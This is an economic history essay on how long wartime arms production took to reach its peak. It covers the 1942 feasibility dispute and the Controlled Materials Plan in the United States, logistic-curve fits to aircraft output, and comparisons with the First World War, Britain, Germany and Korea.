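In early 1942 the War Production Board asked how much the country could produce. Robert Nathan, an economist, led its Planning Committee, and Simon Kuznets, a pioneer of national income statistics, headed the committee's research. *The size of the U.S. armed forces during World War II* (2001) describes their approach as an analysis of national product and the labour force. They estimated what the economy could produce with nearly everyone at work, then how much of that output could go to the war.

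At its first meeting, on 20 February 1942, the committee estimated that the country could produce $40 billion of munitions and war construction that year, out of a national income of $105 to $110 billion, and $60 billion in 1943, out of about $125 billion. The schedules for 1942 already came to $47 billion, up from $27 billion in December 1941. Equipping an army of 3.6 million men would have added $8 billion, which the economy could have managed, but larger programmes for ships, Lend-Lease and new plants then took the total past $40 billion.

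The president's programme aimed much higher, at $140 to $150 billion of spending by September 1943. The committee estimated that output from January 1942 to that date would come to about $85 billion, or $100 billion including the forces' pay and food. Donald Nelson, the Board's chairman, nevertheless decided to aim for the higher goal in 1942.

The committee returned to the question in September, after Kuznets had prepared a full analysis. In October he proposed $75 billion for 1943 instead of the planned $97 billion, which included work left over from 1942. Aircraft, merchant ships and aid to allies would keep their $49 billion, and everything else would shrink from $48 billion to $26 billion. Shortages of individual materials supported his proposal. Copper was 26 percent short and aluminium 14 percent short, according to the Board's statistics chief.

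Kuznets's ceiling was uncertain. In February the committee estimated the 1943 ceiling at $60 billion, and in October he estimated it at $75 billion, though the two totals may not cover the same things. Munitions alone came to $31.6 billion in 1942 and $56.4 billion in 1943, at 1943 costs. With some construction added, the February estimates were about right.

Lieutenant General Brehon Somervell, who ran the army's supply command, rejected the analysis. According to general histories, he distrusted dollar totals that kept changing and saw no use for the new board the committee wanted, which would join strategy to production. At the Board's meeting of 6 October he conceded that the 1942 goals would probably be met three months late, but pointed out that cutting them would force the army to recalculate its whole supply programme. Kuznets suggested leaving the goals alone and scheduling production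 three months behind them, which would have the same effect as a cut and provoke less opposition.

The two sides reached a compromise after about two weeks, according to HistoryNet. The military conceded that its goals "ought not be far in front of estimated maximum production", and Nelson agreed to a plan in which both officers and civilians would help allocate materials. The military chiefs then cut the 1943 programme to about $80 billion, according to general histories, and made the cuts selectively, as Kuznets had proposed. That reduction ended the tank ramp. At the start of 1943 Nelson reported war production of $59 billion for 1942, which Time put at $9 billion below the original goal. His total evidently covered more than the committee's.

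### How over-ordering left plants idle

Ordering more weapons than the economy can build can reduce the number it finishes, because a weapon needs all of its parts. Suppose there is steel for 100 tanks and the army orders 150. If the hull makers get enough steel for 100 hulls but the track makers get enough for only 60 sets of tracks, the army receives 60 tanks. The steel and labour in the other 40 hulls go unused until more tracks are made. HistoryNet mentions aircraft without spark plugs and warships without watertight hatches.

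Until 1943 the government mainly used priority ratings to decide who got scarce materials. A manufacturer had to fill an order rated A-1 before one rated A-2. No official wanted the blame for a late project, so officials gave A-1 ratings freely, and contractors passed them on to their suppliers. Once most orders had the top rating, it no longer showed suppliers which to fill first. In November 1941 officials divided A-1 into ten grades, from A-1-a to A-1-j, and later added higher ratings. Landon-Lane and Rockoff call the rating a "hunting license" because it let a firm look for materials but did not guarantee it any.

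Firms protected themselves by hoarding. A Planning Committee staff member reported in September 1942 that inventories had grown faster than sales since 1939 and were badly unbalanced. He blamed the ratings and the armed services' loans to contractors. The loans made it easier to buy materials early, so in this case money made the shortages worse.

Nathan and his colleague Fred Searls thought the biggest waste was in construction. Unneeded plants took steel that existing plants could have used, and took workers from districts where war factories were short of them. In the critical-path example, this would be like paying for a second building while the tooling for the first is late.

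### The Controlled Materials Plan

The Board's first replacement for the ratings, the Production Requirements Plan of 1942, had each manufacturer report its contracts and stocks so that the Board could decide what the manufacturer might buy. Making these decisions overwhelmed the Board's small staff. In September the Planning Committee recommended allocating materials to whole weapons programmes instead, and Ferdinand Eberstadt, an investment banker who had joined the Board from the Army-Navy Munitions Board, designed the new system.

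The Controlled Materials Plan, which the Board announced in November 1942, rationed only steel, copper and aluminium. Seven claimant agencies, among them the army, the navy and the Maritime Commission, told the Board how much of each metal they needed. The Board compared the total with expected supply and set monthly allotments for each agency. An agency whose allotment was too small had to cut its programme. Each agency divided its metal among its main contractors, who received allotment numbers that worked like ration tickets. The contractors passed the numbers on to their subcontractors, and the mills filled orders that carried a number. Firms that sold standard parts to many customers got their metal directly from the Board. Cheating carried a fine of $10,000, a year in prison or both.

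In the last quarter of 1943, the agencies asked for 19.6 million short tons of carbon steel when the mills were expected to supply 15.4 million. The Board allotted 16.7 million, and the agencies passed 15.9 million on to contractors. Under the ratings, the mills could have received orders for all 19.6 million tons and had to decide which to fill.

The Controlled Materials Plan did not take full effect until the ramp was nearly over. A trial began in April 1943, and the War Production Board made the plan compulsory in July. Landon-Lane and Rockoff suspect that staffing caused much of the delay, since few people with experience of materials control were willing to move to Washington.

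### Did central planning speed up output?

Many historians have given the plan much of the credit for American war production. Eliot Janeway's *The Struggle for Survival* (1951) established this view, noting that munitions output rose from just over $30 billion in 1942 to nearly $60 billion in 1943, after the plan's introduction. The army's official history compared the launch of the plan to D-Day. Others gave it less credit. Paul Koistinen considered it very important as one part of a larger system, and Seymour Harris had called it oversold in 1945.

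Landon-Lane and Rockoff object that annual figures hide the order of events. On the Board's monthly index, munitions output had reached 86 percent of its wartime maximum by July 1943, when the plan became compulsory. Kuznets's own estimate of war output rose by only 2.3 percent between the second and fourth quarters of that year. Landon-Lane and Rockoff also tested the monthly series for changes in trend and found that growth sped up in January 1942, after Pearl Harbor, and slowed around the end of 1943 or early 1944. They found no general acceleration when the plan took effect.

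Their second argument is that metal was no longer very scarce. In the fourth quarter of 1943, the agencies issued contractors only 88 percent of their available aluminium and 96 percent of their copper. They would hardly have left any unissued if metal had still been very scarce. Copper production had already peaked in June, and aluminium production peaked in October, because orders were falling.

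The plan might still have helped firms use labour and metal better. In the Maritime Commission's shipyards, output per hour rose by about 12 percent between July 1943 and its peak a few months later. Landon-Lane and Rockoff treat this gain as the most the plan could have added, and attribute most of it to long runs of the same ship. In aircraft, the agency that allocated aluminium overstated its needs for two quarters and did not cut its programme to fit its allotment. The plan's rules therefore barely affected aircraft until just before output peaked.

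Landon-Lane and Rockoff also answer two possible defences of the plan. The first is that manufacturers could have changed their behaviour as soon as they heard of it, in November 1942, but the Board had little credibility by then, and a firm that expected rationing had reason to hoard. The second is that the plan could have kept output from collapsing after the peak, but a factory with its workers, tools and suppliers in place can normally keep up its rate as long as orders continue.

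The paper seems to have drawn no detailed rebuttal, but its evidence doesn't rule out that the plan helped. Landon-Lane and Rockoff estimate that the plan had a positive effect on monthly growth in every series except aircraft, though the estimates are too imprecise to distinguish from zero. The timing test also covers only the ration tickets. The settlement of the feasibility dispute had cut the 1943 programme months before the tickets came into use. That cut was also a central decision, and it may be one reason metal was no longer scarce by the summer.

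Landon-Lane and Rockoff think that most of the delay was the time it took to build plants, and that firms' pursuit of profit coordinated much of the effort. They compare 1942 to the California gold rush of 1849. Corporate profits after tax rose by about 40 percent between 1939 and 1942, and the aluminium company Alcoa, which critics had accused of expanding too slowly, tripled its output from 1941 to 1943 once the government offered to finance new plants. The comparison fits how quickly firms and workers moved into war production, but it fits less well with the government paying for and owning many of the plants and being the only customer for much of their output.

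Prewar planning is more likely to have shortened the lag. Officers had surveyed some 30,000 firms by 1940, and more than 90 percent of the army's wartime ordnance contracts went to companies they had surveyed, according to Hacker. The Winchester Repeating Arms Company judged that this early contact saved it a year in expanding M1 rifle production. This is one firm's estimate of its own work, but in the critical-path example, too, the cheapest way to save time was to start the long jobs before the contract.

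## What shape did the production curve have?

American aircraft output climbed slowly for two years, rose fastest in 1943, when it was already past half of its peak, and then stopped rising within a few months. The rise was S-shaped, but its lower half took twice as long as its upper half. Forecasters often describe increases in production with a standard S-curve, which would miss this difference because its two halves take equally long.

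### The logistic curve

The standard S-curve is the logistic:

q(t) = K / (1 + e^(−r(t − m))).

Here q(t) is output in month t and e is about 2.718. K is the ceiling, which output approaches but never reaches, and the midpoint m is the month in which output is half of K. The growth rate r governs the early months. While output is far below K, it multiplies by e^r each month, so at r = 0.1 it grows about 10.5 percent a month and a little more than triples in a year.

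Sandberg, Armstrong and colleagues (2021), in *Sigmoids behaving badly*, write the same curve as a rule for growth. In the symbols used here, output grows each month by

r × q × (1 − q/K).

The r × q term makes output grow faster as it rises. The bracket slows that growth, falling from close to 1 at the start to one half at the midpoint and close to zero near the ceiling. The monthly gain in aircraft output is largest at the midpoint and shrinks each month after it.

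The curve is symmetric about its midpoint, so output takes as long to climb from 10 to 50 percent of the ceiling as from 50 to 90 percent, whatever the values of K and r. Output is at 10 percent when the denominator equals 10, so e^(−r(t − m)) must be 9, which happens ln 9 / r, or about 2.2/r, months before the midpoint. At 90 percent the same term is 1/9, which happens about 2.2/r months after the midpoint. Each climb takes about 22 months with r = 0.1 and about 11 months with r = 0.2.

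There is no strong reason to expect an arms programme to follow this formula. *Probabilistic feasibility space of scaling up green hydrogen supply* (Odenweller, Ueckerdt and colleagues, 2022) traces its use for new technologies to a theory about buyers, in which a few adopt early and a much larger group waits for lower costs and reliable performance. Wartime aircraft had essentially one buyer, the government, which wanted all of them at once. Growth was self-reinforcing to some extent, because trained workers trained others, but nothing required output to slow down in the same way it had sped up.

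### The test on aircraft

Monthly aircraft acceptances passed 10 percent of their peak in January 1941, 50 percent in November 1942 and 90 percent in October 1943. The rise from 10 to 50 percent took 22 months, and the rise from 50 to 90 percent took 11. A logistic curve that matched the first rise would have reached about 7,300 aircraft a month in January 1944 and 90 percent of the peak only in September. Factories actually delivered 8,766 aircraft that January, and output was falling by September.

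Little of this is due to the 450 aircraft a month that factories already made in May 1940. If we count only the output added after that month, the two stretches take 19 and 11 months. The best-known asymmetric S-curve, the Gompertz curve, fits worse than the logistic because it levels off gradually, taking 57 percent longer over the second stretch than over the first, whereas aircraft production took longer over the first.

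January-to-January growth factors show the same pattern. They come from the monthly tables in *Aircraft and Equipment*, which also give the airframe weight of the aircraft accepted.

| Period | Increase in aircraft per month | Growth factor, number of aircraft | Growth factor, airframe weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| January 1940 to January 1941 | 758 | 3.97 | 2.60 |
| January 1941 to January 1942 | 1,958 | 2.93 | 3.87 |
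| January 1942 to January 1943 | 2,042 | 1.69 | 2.38 |
| January 1943 to January 1944 | 3,753 | 1.75 | 2.47 |
| January 1944 to January 1945 | −2,346 | 0.73 | 0.92 |

On a logistic curve the growth factor falls every year. The small rise in 1943 occurred mostly because January 1943 was a weak month after a rush in December. Growth factors calculated from first-quarter averages do fall each year, from 3.9 to 3.0, 1.8 and 1.6. The increases in the second column are harder to reconcile with the formula. The largest came in 1943, entirely after output had reached half its peak, when a logistic curve would already have been flattening.

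### Orders, not factories, partly set the ceiling

The formula treats K as a limit set by the thing that grows, but the services cut their aircraft programmes in 1944, so the highest month doesn't show how much the factories could have produced. Employment in the industry, including suppliers and subcontractors, peaked at almost 2.1 million in December 1943, according to *The Production Record*. Output per worker kept rising. Airframe weight accepted per employee per month rose from 21 pounds in January 1941 to 49 in March 1943 and 96 in May 1944, though some of that gain came from the shift to large aircraft, which need less labour per pound.

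A higher ceiling would make the curve look more regular. Suppose the factories could eventually have made 12,000 aircraft a month. Output passed 10 percent of that in April 1941 and half of it 23 months later, in March 1943. A symmetric curve would have reached 90 percent after another 23 months, in February 1945. The fast growth of 1943 would then be the steep middle of a longer S-curve that the cuts interrupted. But the evidence for so high a ceiling is weak. Output had already been flat for five months before it began to fall, and nobody can say how many aircraft the factories would have made with more orders.

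### Heavier aircraft

The number of aircraft produced understates how much production grew, because a small trainer counts the same as a four-engine bomber. Trainers fell from 45 percent of the aircraft accepted in 1940 to 8 percent in 1944, while heavy and very heavy bombers rose from 1 percent to 17 percent. Between those years, annual output rose 16-fold by number of aircraft. *The Production Record* gives a 45-fold increase by airframe weight, including spare parts. Without the spares, the increase was about 42-fold. The average aircraft weighed less than 3,500 pounds at the beginning of 1941 and almost 11,000 at the end of 1944.

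Weight is a better measure of the factories' work than the number of aircraft, though still an imperfect one, because designing a fighter can take as much effort per aircraft as designing a much heavier transport. By weight, output peaked in May 1944, two months later than by number. It reached 10 percent of its peak in October 1941, nine months later than the count did, then 50 percent in April 1943 and 90 percent in February 1944. The rise from 10 to 50 percent therefore took 18 months and the rise from 50 to 90 percent took 10, so the curve is not symmetric by weight either.

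The year of fastest growth also depends on what one counts. In percentage terms, total output by number grew most in 1941, when it more than tripled, and heavy-bomber output grew most in 1942, when it rose from 313 aircraft to 2,576. *The Production Record* calls 1942 the most significant year for the heavy-bomber programme on this basis, although more than half of the heavy bombers built between 1940 and 1944 came in 1944.

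### Many plants, one total

The national figure adds up dozens of plants that started at different times, so it takes longer to climb than the output of a single plant. If five identical plants each climb from 10 to 90 percent of their full rate in 11 months along a logistic curve, and each starts six months after the one before, their combined output takes 25 months to make the same climb and rises in nearly a straight line in the middle. Someone who saw only the total would conclude that a plant takes more than twice as long to ramp up as it does.

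The American total followed a similar pattern. Based on a rough split of the plant tables in *Aircraft and Equipment*, plants that had delivered fewer than ten aircraft by the end of 1941 supplied about 7 percent of all acceptances in 1942, 24 percent in 1943 and 38 percent in 1944. Established plants therefore produced nearly all of the early growth, and new plants produced a large part of the late growth.

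| Aircraft accepted | 1942 | 1943 | 1944 |
|---|---|---|---|
| P-47 fighter, Republic, Farmingdale (existing plant) | 516 | 3,026 | 3,901 |
| P-47 fighter, Republic, Evansville (new) | 10 | 1,131 | 3,087 |
| B-17 bomber, Boeing, Seattle (existing plant) | 1,259 | 2,340 | 2,837 |
| B-17 bomber, Douglas, Long Beach (new) | 85 | 952 | 1,271 |
| C-47 transport, Douglas, Oklahoma City (new) | 0 | 465 | 3,363 |

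Farmingdale's output of P-47s grew by 29 percent in 1944, while Evansville's almost tripled. The late acceleration in national output was due in good part to plants such as Evansville and Oklahoma City, which the government had paid for around the same time and which ramped up together. A different construction schedule would have changed the shape of the national curve, even if every plant had ramped up the same way.

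### Monthly output and aircraft in use

The armed services fought with their accumulated stock of aircraft. Because monthly output rose so late, most aircraft arrived late too. Of the 299,230 military aircraft accepted from January 1940 to August 1945, about four fifths arrived in or after November 1942, when monthly output passed half its peak.

| End of | Accepted since January 1940 | Share of the total | Aircraft on hand, Army Air Forces |
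|---|---|---|---|
| 1940 | 6,028 | 2% | 3,961 |
| 1941 | 25,473 | 9% | 12,297 |
| 1942 | 73,148 | 24% | 33,304 |
| 1943 | 158,581 | 53% | 64,232 |
| 1944 | 253,853 | 85% | 72,726 |
| August 1945 | 299,230 | 100% | 63,715 |

The last column covers only the army's air arm, which received a little more than half of the deliveries. The navy and the Allies took almost all the rest. The air arm's stock peaked at 79,908 aircraft in July 1944, four months after monthly output peaked. The stock had reached 10 percent of its peak in August 1941, half in March 1943 and 90 percent in March 1944, each time four to seven months after monthly output reached the same share of its own peak.

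The gap between peak output and the peak number on hand was longer for individual aircraft types. Trainer output peaked in December 1942, but the number of trainers on hand kept rising until May 1944. Heavy-bomber output peaked in March 1944, and the number on hand peaked thirteen months later, in April 1945. The number on hand keeps rising after output begins to fall, as long as deliveries exceed losses and retirements.

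Losses and retirements grew with the stock of aircraft. In 1942 the Army Air Forces received 26,448 aircraft and its stock rose by about 21,000, so roughly one new aircraft in five replaced one that had crashed, worn out or otherwise left the force. In 1944, at the peak of production, it received 51,547 but its stock rose by only 8,494, so about five in six new aircraft were replacements.

Some forecasters apply the logistic formula to the running total instead of the monthly flow. Sandberg and colleagues note that the total is smoother and easier to fit. For the wartime aircraft, the running total reached 10 percent of its final value in February 1942, half in November 1943 and 90 percent in March 1945. These intervals of 21 and 16 months are closer to a symmetric S than the monthly figures are. But the final value is just the number of aircraft built by the time Japan surrendered, so all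 three dates would have been different if the war had ended a year later.

### Guessing the ceiling from early data

We can use the aircraft figures to test how well the logistic formula predicts peak output from data partway through a ramp. For each of four assumed ceilings, the table shows how closely the best logistic curve fits quarterly averages of monthly output, first with data to the end of 1941 and then to the end of 1942. The miss is the square root of the average squared difference between the curve and actual output, in aircraft a month.

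| Assumed ceiling, aircraft a month | Miss, data for 1940–41 | Miss, data for 1940–42 | Output in 1943 implied by the 1940–42 curve |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6,000 | 36 | 89 | 65,000 |
| 7,000 | 35 | 77 | 71,000 |
| 9,000 | 35 | 110 | 78,000 |
| 12,000 | 36 | 146 | 85,000 |

Data through the end of 1941 do not give a useful estimate of the ceiling. Limits of 6,000 and 12,000 aircraft fit equally well, and even a curve with no ceiling misses by only 43. The curve with no ceiling would have reached more than 27,000 aircraft a month by early 1944, three times what the factories delivered.

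A year later, with data through December 1942, the best-fitting curve underestimates the peak. Its ceiling is about 6,800 aircraft a month, with a 95 percent range of roughly 5,800 to 8,200 under the usual statistical method, which assumes that one quarter's error is unrelated to the next. Output passed 6,800 five months later, in May 1943, and peaked at just over 9,000. The curve also implies about 70,000 aircraft for 1943, 18 percent fewer than the 85,433 that the factories delivered. The ceiling of 12,000 fits the early data worst of the four, yet its curve comes within a few hundred aircraft of the actual output for 1943. That was luck, because the same curve keeps rising through 1944, when real output fell.

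The estimate is low because output grew almost linearly in 1942, with the monthly average rising by 532, 521 and 564 aircraft in successive quarters. On a logistic curve, growth is steady only around the midpoint, so the fit places the midpoint in the spring of 1942 and the ceiling at twice the output of that time. But the steady rise reflected shortages, and the new plants had barely started. Odenweller and colleagues warn that when a forecaster estimates the ceiling freely, the estimate is very sensitive to the last few data points, and a temporary slowdown can look like the approach to a limit.

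Sandberg and colleagues explain why more careful fitting does not solve the problem. Early output depends almost entirely on r, because the ceiling acts only through the brake, which is negligible while output is small. Early data can therefore be used to estimate the growth rate but not the ceiling, and the reverse is true of late data. They also construct a family of curves in which the brake has no effect until output reaches half of the ceiling. Below that point, curves with quite different ceilings are identical, so even perfect measurements could not tell them apart. A formula with only three parameters will still produce a number, but they call the result "spurious certainty", and the narrow range from the 1942 data is an example.

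Even when a process is logistic, early measurements give a poor estimate of its ceiling. *Parameter estimation and uncertainty quantification using information geometry* (2021) finds, using simulated logistic data, an extremely wide range of plausible ceilings when the data stop around the middle of the rise. *Forecasting* (2020), a broad survey of forecasting methods, reports that some practitioners trust no estimate of the ceiling made before the midpoint. It adds that fitting programs tend to flatten the curve as early and as low as the data permit, and recommends choosing the acceptable fit with the highest ceiling. That advice would have helped in 1942, but following it in 1944 would have led a forecaster to miss the decline.

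Failures of this kind are common outside arms production. Sandberg and colleagues collect forecasts of the year world oil production would peak, many based on fitted curves, and find that most were too early. A forecast published in July 2020 put the eventual number of COVID-19 infections worldwide at 14.12 million, but by September 2021 the count was at least ten times as high. The typical error is to expect growth to slow soon after the forecast is made, whenever that is.

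Donald Nelson's August 1942 forecast of about 92,000 aircraft for 1943 was 8 percent too high, less than half the error of the logistic fit, even though the fit uses four more months of data. Nelson did better because he had the War Production Board's information on plants under construction and supplies of aluminium and machine tools, which affected 1943 production far more directly than the path of output in 1941 did.

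## Were the lags similar in other countries, in the First World War and in Korea?

The lag to peak output in other wars and countries ranged from about two to eight years, compared with 46 months for American aircraft in the Second World War. Much of the spread comes from the choice of starting date and how fast governments committed money. British aircraft output peaked 54 months after war broke out in September 1939, and German munitions output peaked after 58 months. American aircraft output in 1917 and 1918 seems to have taken only 15 months to peak, but the war ended while output was still rising.

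### The American aircraft programme of 1917

When the United States declared war on Germany in April 1917, the army had no stocks of equipment, no production plans and no detailed specifications for many items, according to the army historian Frank Schubert. American factories had built fewer than 800 aircraft in the previous twelve months, mostly trainers for foreign governments. In June a joint army and navy board recommended building about 22,000 within a year. On 24 July President Wilson signed an appropriation of $640 million for aircraft, then the largest sum Congress had ever voted for a single purpose. The War Department had assured Congress that the aircraft would be at the front by May 1918, according to *American Failure*, an account of the programme.

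| Month | Trainers | DH-4 combat aircraft | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| July 1917 | 56 | 0 | 56 |
| October 1917 | 340 | 0 | 340 |
| January 1918 | 729 | 0 | 729 |
| March 1918 | 934 | 4 | 938 |
| May 1918 | 585 | 153 | 738 |
| July 1918 | 663 | 480 | 1,143 |
| September 1918 | 365 | 653 | 1,018 |
| October 1918 | 532 | 1,097 | 1,629 |
| November 1918 | 483 | 1,036 | 1,519 |

Trainer output peaked in March 1918, eight months after the appropriation, because Curtiss was already building a suitable model. Output then fell as the flying schools filled up, and the same happened in 1943.

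Combat aircraft took longer because the army had no design of its own. It chose the DH-4, a British two-seater for observation and bombing, and received a sample in July 1917. Engineers had to fit it with American guns, instruments and the new Liberty engine, and they did not settle the standard version until April 1918. Monthly output rose from 15 in April to 1,097 in October. Factories had delivered 181 DH-4s by the end of May, when Congress had expected the aircraft to be at the front. Engineers also tried to fit the Liberty engine to a British fighter, the Bristol, but gave up in June 1918.

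The army filled the gap by buying from countries that already had an aircraft industry. It ordered 5,875 aircraft from French factories for delivery by July 1918, and sent France timber, metal and about 1,000 machine tools in return. By the Armistice of November 1918 it had received 4,881 aircraft from France.

### When the war ends before the peak

Production was highest in October 1918, the last full month of the war and 15 months after the appropriation. Factories delivered 1,651 aircraft of all types that month, counting a few that the table leaves out. The true lag to peak must be longer, because output was still rising steeply and the army had thousands of newer aircraft on order, including 4,000 of an improved DH-4. If output had stayed at the October rate, the factories would have completed the 22,000 aircraft in about 23 months instead of 12.

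Statisticians call data like these censored, meaning that observation stopped before the event of interest. Like a cut in orders, censoring shortens the measured lags to 10 and 50 percent of peak output. The next table compares the lags if output really peaked in October with the lags if it would eventually have reached twice the October level.

| Lag from July 1917, in months | Peak of 1,651 a month | Peak of 3,302 a month |
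|---|---|---|
| To 10% of peak | 2 | 3 |
| To 50% of peak | 8 | 15 |
| To peak | 15 | More than 15 |

Here even the lag to half of peak could be almost twice as long as it appears. Comparing output after the same number of months is safer. In August 1941, 15 months after Roosevelt called for 50,000 aircraft, factories delivered 1,851. They had started from a higher rate, 450 a month, and were building heavier aircraft. Neither programme was clearly ahead by then.

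### Guns, shells and ships in the First World War

The army supply statistics come from *The War with Germany*, a summary that Colonel Leonard Ayres compiled for the War Department in 1919. The army began the war with 900 field guns, enough for 500,000 men. The first plan for 42 divisions required about 3,200 light guns, including reserves. Equipping the divisions in a reasonable time would take 300 or 400 guns a month, but after that factories would need to make only about 100 a month to replace losses. A country that begins a war without stocks therefore has to build far more capacity than it will need later, a problem the American tank plants also had in 1943.

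Factories completed 1,642 artillery units for the army before the Armistice, and the total passed 3,000 by the end of April 1919. Some of the work on the later units was done before the Armistice, because hundreds of guns had been missing a single part. American forces in France had 3,499 guns, including 477 made in America, and used 130 of the American-made guns in battle.

Shell output was also still rising when the war ended. Factories made more than 2 million complete rounds in August 1918 and more than 3 million in October, 16 months after the large army appropriation of June 1917. Most of these arrived too late to be fired. Factories had built 64 light tanks by the Armistice and 778 by the end of March 1919.

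Rifles came much sooner because several American plants were just finishing large orders for the British Enfield rifle. The army adapted the design to its own cartridge, and the plants began making the new version in August 1917, four months after the declaration of war. They had made almost 2.3 million by November 1918. Plants built for British orders also helped the United States make as much smokeless powder while it was in the war as Britain and France combined.

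Many of the ships the United States built for the First World War arrived too late to serve in it. According to the National Park Service, two neighbouring yards in Massachusetts built 71 destroyers for the wartime navy, most of which entered service after the Armistice. The best-known case is the Hog Island shipyard in Philadelphia. On 13 September 1917, the government signed a contract for a yard with 50 slipways and for 180 ships. Workers laid the first keel in February 1918 and launched the ship, the *Quistconck*, in August. The yard delivered it on 3 December, 15 months after the contract and three weeks after the Armistice, according to IMarEST's *Hog Islanders*. The first ship took 1,160,000 hours of labour, the second 601,000 and the third 400,000. Some of that drop occurred because the yard was still unfinished while workers built the first ship.

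Construction at Hog Island continued after the war, so its lag to peak can be measured. The delivery dates in Naval Marine Archive's *General Cargo Ships Built in Atlantic Coast Shipyards* show that the yard delivered two cargo ships in December 1918, five in April 1919 and a peak of eight in September 1919, which it matched in April 1920. Output passed half its peak after 19 months and reached the peak after 24. These figures exclude the 12 troop transports the yard also built. The government eventually cancelled 58 of the 180 ships, according to Shipping Today & Yesterday's *The Emergency American Ships of World War I*.

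Hog Island took three months longer to deliver its first ship than the first Liberty yards did in 1941. At its peak it produced eight ships a month from 50 slipways, or about two per slipway a year, compared with about eight for the Liberty yards in 1943. However, there was little reason to hurry once the war was over.

### Britain before and after 1939

Britain chose to rearm slowly at first. Until March 1938, the government told firms not to let rearmament interfere with their ordinary trade. It had announced rearmament in March 1935, and in February 1936 the cabinet approved a plan for about 8,000 aircraft over three years. Spending on the air force rose from about £27 million in fiscal 1935 to £50 million in 1936, £82 million in 1937 and £134 million in 1938. The dates and spending figures in this part come from general histories.

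Some of the early money went into shadow factories, which the government paid for and experienced manufacturers ran. Car makers such as Austin, Rover and Daimler made parts for Bristol aircraft engines. The government wanted trained managers, tools and floor space ready before a war. Even so, a new factory could be slow to start production. Builders began a large Spitfire plant at Castle Bromwich, near Birmingham, in the summer of 1938, and it delivered its first aircraft almost two years later, in June 1940. Ford's first bomber at Willow Run took 17 months. Castle Bromwich later built more Spitfires than any other factory.

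The next table sets yearly output beside that of Germany and the United States, with each year as a share of 1944 in brackets.

| Year | Britain | Germany | United States |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1939 | 7,940 (30%) | 8,295 (21%) | 2,141 (2%) |
| 1940 | 15,049 (57%) | 10,826 (27%) | 6,086 (6%) |
| 1941 | 20,094 (76%) | 11,776 (30%) | 26,277 (27%) |
| 1942 | 23,672 (89%) | 15,596 (39%) | 47,836 (50%) |
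| 1943 | 26,263 (99%) | 25,527 (64%) | 85,898 (89%) |
| 1944 | 26,461 (100%) | 39,807 (100%) | 96,318 (100%) |

British monthly output passed half of its peak in the spring or early summer of 1940, about 50 months after the plan of February 1936. It peaked in March 1944, 97 months after the plan.

The eight years are a poor measure of how long British factories needed, because the air force was buying on a modest scale for the first two. Output reached half of its peak a little over two years after the spring of 1938, when the cabinet dropped its rule about ordinary trade and approved 12,000 aircraft over two years. That is close to the 30 months in the United States. The number of aircraft produced then grew slowly because Britain was short of workers and was switching to heavy bombers. It rose by only 12 percent between 1942 and 1944, while output by weight rose by roughly half.

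Lord Beaverbrook, the newspaper owner whom Churchill made minister of aircraft production in May 1940, has received much of the credit for that year's jump in output. Monthly output rose from roughly 700 aircraft in February to more than 1,600 in July. Beaverbrook concentrated work on a few urgently needed types and pushed factories to work very long hours. But output had already reached nearly 1,100 in April, before he took office, and most of those factories dated from the expansion that began in 1936. For much the same reason, historians disagree about how much credit Albert Speer deserves for German arms production.

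### Speer and the German "armaments miracle"

Speer became Hitler's armaments minister in February 1942. The ministry's index of munitions output more than tripled between early 1942 and its peak in July 1944, despite heavy Allied bombing. Measured from Speer's appointment, the lag was 29 months. If the growth came from investment made before he took office, the real lag was about twice as long.

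*Demystifying the German "armament miracle" during World War II* (Budraß, Scherner and Streb, 2005) summarises the case for Speer before challenging it. Employment in German arms production grew by only 30 percent between January 1942 and July 1944, on rough post-war estimates, so output per worker appears to have more than doubled. The usual explanation is a set of reforms. Speer's ministry cut the number of weapon types and the frequency of design changes, dropped polishing and other finishing work that did not improve a weapon's performance, and made firms share their methods through committees. In May 1942 the government also replaced most cost-plus contracts, under which a firm earned more profit when its costs rose, with fixed prices that let it keep at least part of any savings.

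Some of the growth comes from how the index was built. Officials chose the unusually weak months of January and February 1942 as its base. They counted weapons made in occupied countries, where output could grow very fast. In occupied Poland, output almost quadrupled between February 1942 and May 1944. They also counted repaired aircraft, which take far less work than new ones.

Budraß and colleagues tested the productivity claim with annual audits of seven firms that made up about half of the aircraft industry. The state's auditing company carried out these audits, which covered accounts, workforces and machinery in detail. Value added per manual worker grew quickly before Speer's appointment and slowly after it.

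| Year | Growth in value added per manual worker |
|---|---|
| 1938 | 17.3% |
| 1939 | 17.3% |
| 1940 | 9.2% |
| 1941 | 6.0% |
| 1942 | 3.5% |
| 1943 | 3.7% |

These rates amount to growth of 59 percent in the four years before Speer and 7 percent in his first two years. The early gains fit a learning curve. At three firms building the Ju 88, Germany's main twin-engine bomber, the average working hours per aircraft fell from 100,000 in October 1939 to 15,317 in August 1941. Heinkel, which officials repeatedly ordered to change products, became less productive over the same years.

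The aircraft industry had also adopted several of the reforms credited to Speer before the war. The aviation ministry introduced fixed prices in 1937 and decided in 1938 to concentrate production on a few types. The firms in the Ju 88 programme, which began in mid-1938, were already exchanging technical knowledge. Before 1941, the seven firms' fixed assets grew by an average of 18.3 percent a year and their manual workforce by 24.5 percent. Growth after that depended heavily on forced labour. At Heinkel's plant in Oranienburg, concentration camp prisoners made up 11 percent of manual workers in September 1942 and 53 percent in March 1944.

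Budrass, Scherner and Streb (2009) conclude that aircraft output and productivity grew much more steadily than the index suggests, and that investment was especially high early in the war. Adam Tooze made a similar argument about the whole economy in his 2006 history of Nazi Germany, emphasising the factories built between 1939 and 1941 and the larger steel allocations that allowed ammunition output to jump in 1942. Scherner and Streb found the same pattern of early gains when they extended the audit work to other arms makers.

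The evidence that Speer had little effect is strong for aircraft up to 1943. But the aviation ministry kept much of its independence from him until March 1944, so his small effect on aircraft is weak evidence about his effect on tanks or ammunition. Budraß and colleagues acknowledge that the aircraft industry may be an exception. The productivity figures also end before 1944, when Speer's ministry took control of aircraft production and output rose by 56 percent. Part of that rise came from a switch from bombers to small fighters, which each take less labour to build.

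However, German munitions output was already at almost a third of its eventual peak when the index began in 1942, and American aircraft output was at 27 percent of its peak when Pearl Harbor was attacked. From those points, German munitions took 29 months to peak and American aircraft took 27. Both figures leave out the earlier years, when the governments paid for most of the plants.

### The Korean War and the plants kept from 1945

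In the Korean War, the United States rearmed with factories left over from the Second World War. The figures here come from general histories and are approximate. Before North Korea attacked the South in June 1950, Congress was considering a defence budget of about $13 billion for the coming fiscal year. It added about $12 billion in September 1950 and $17 billion in January 1951, and later supplements brought the year's total to roughly $48 billion.

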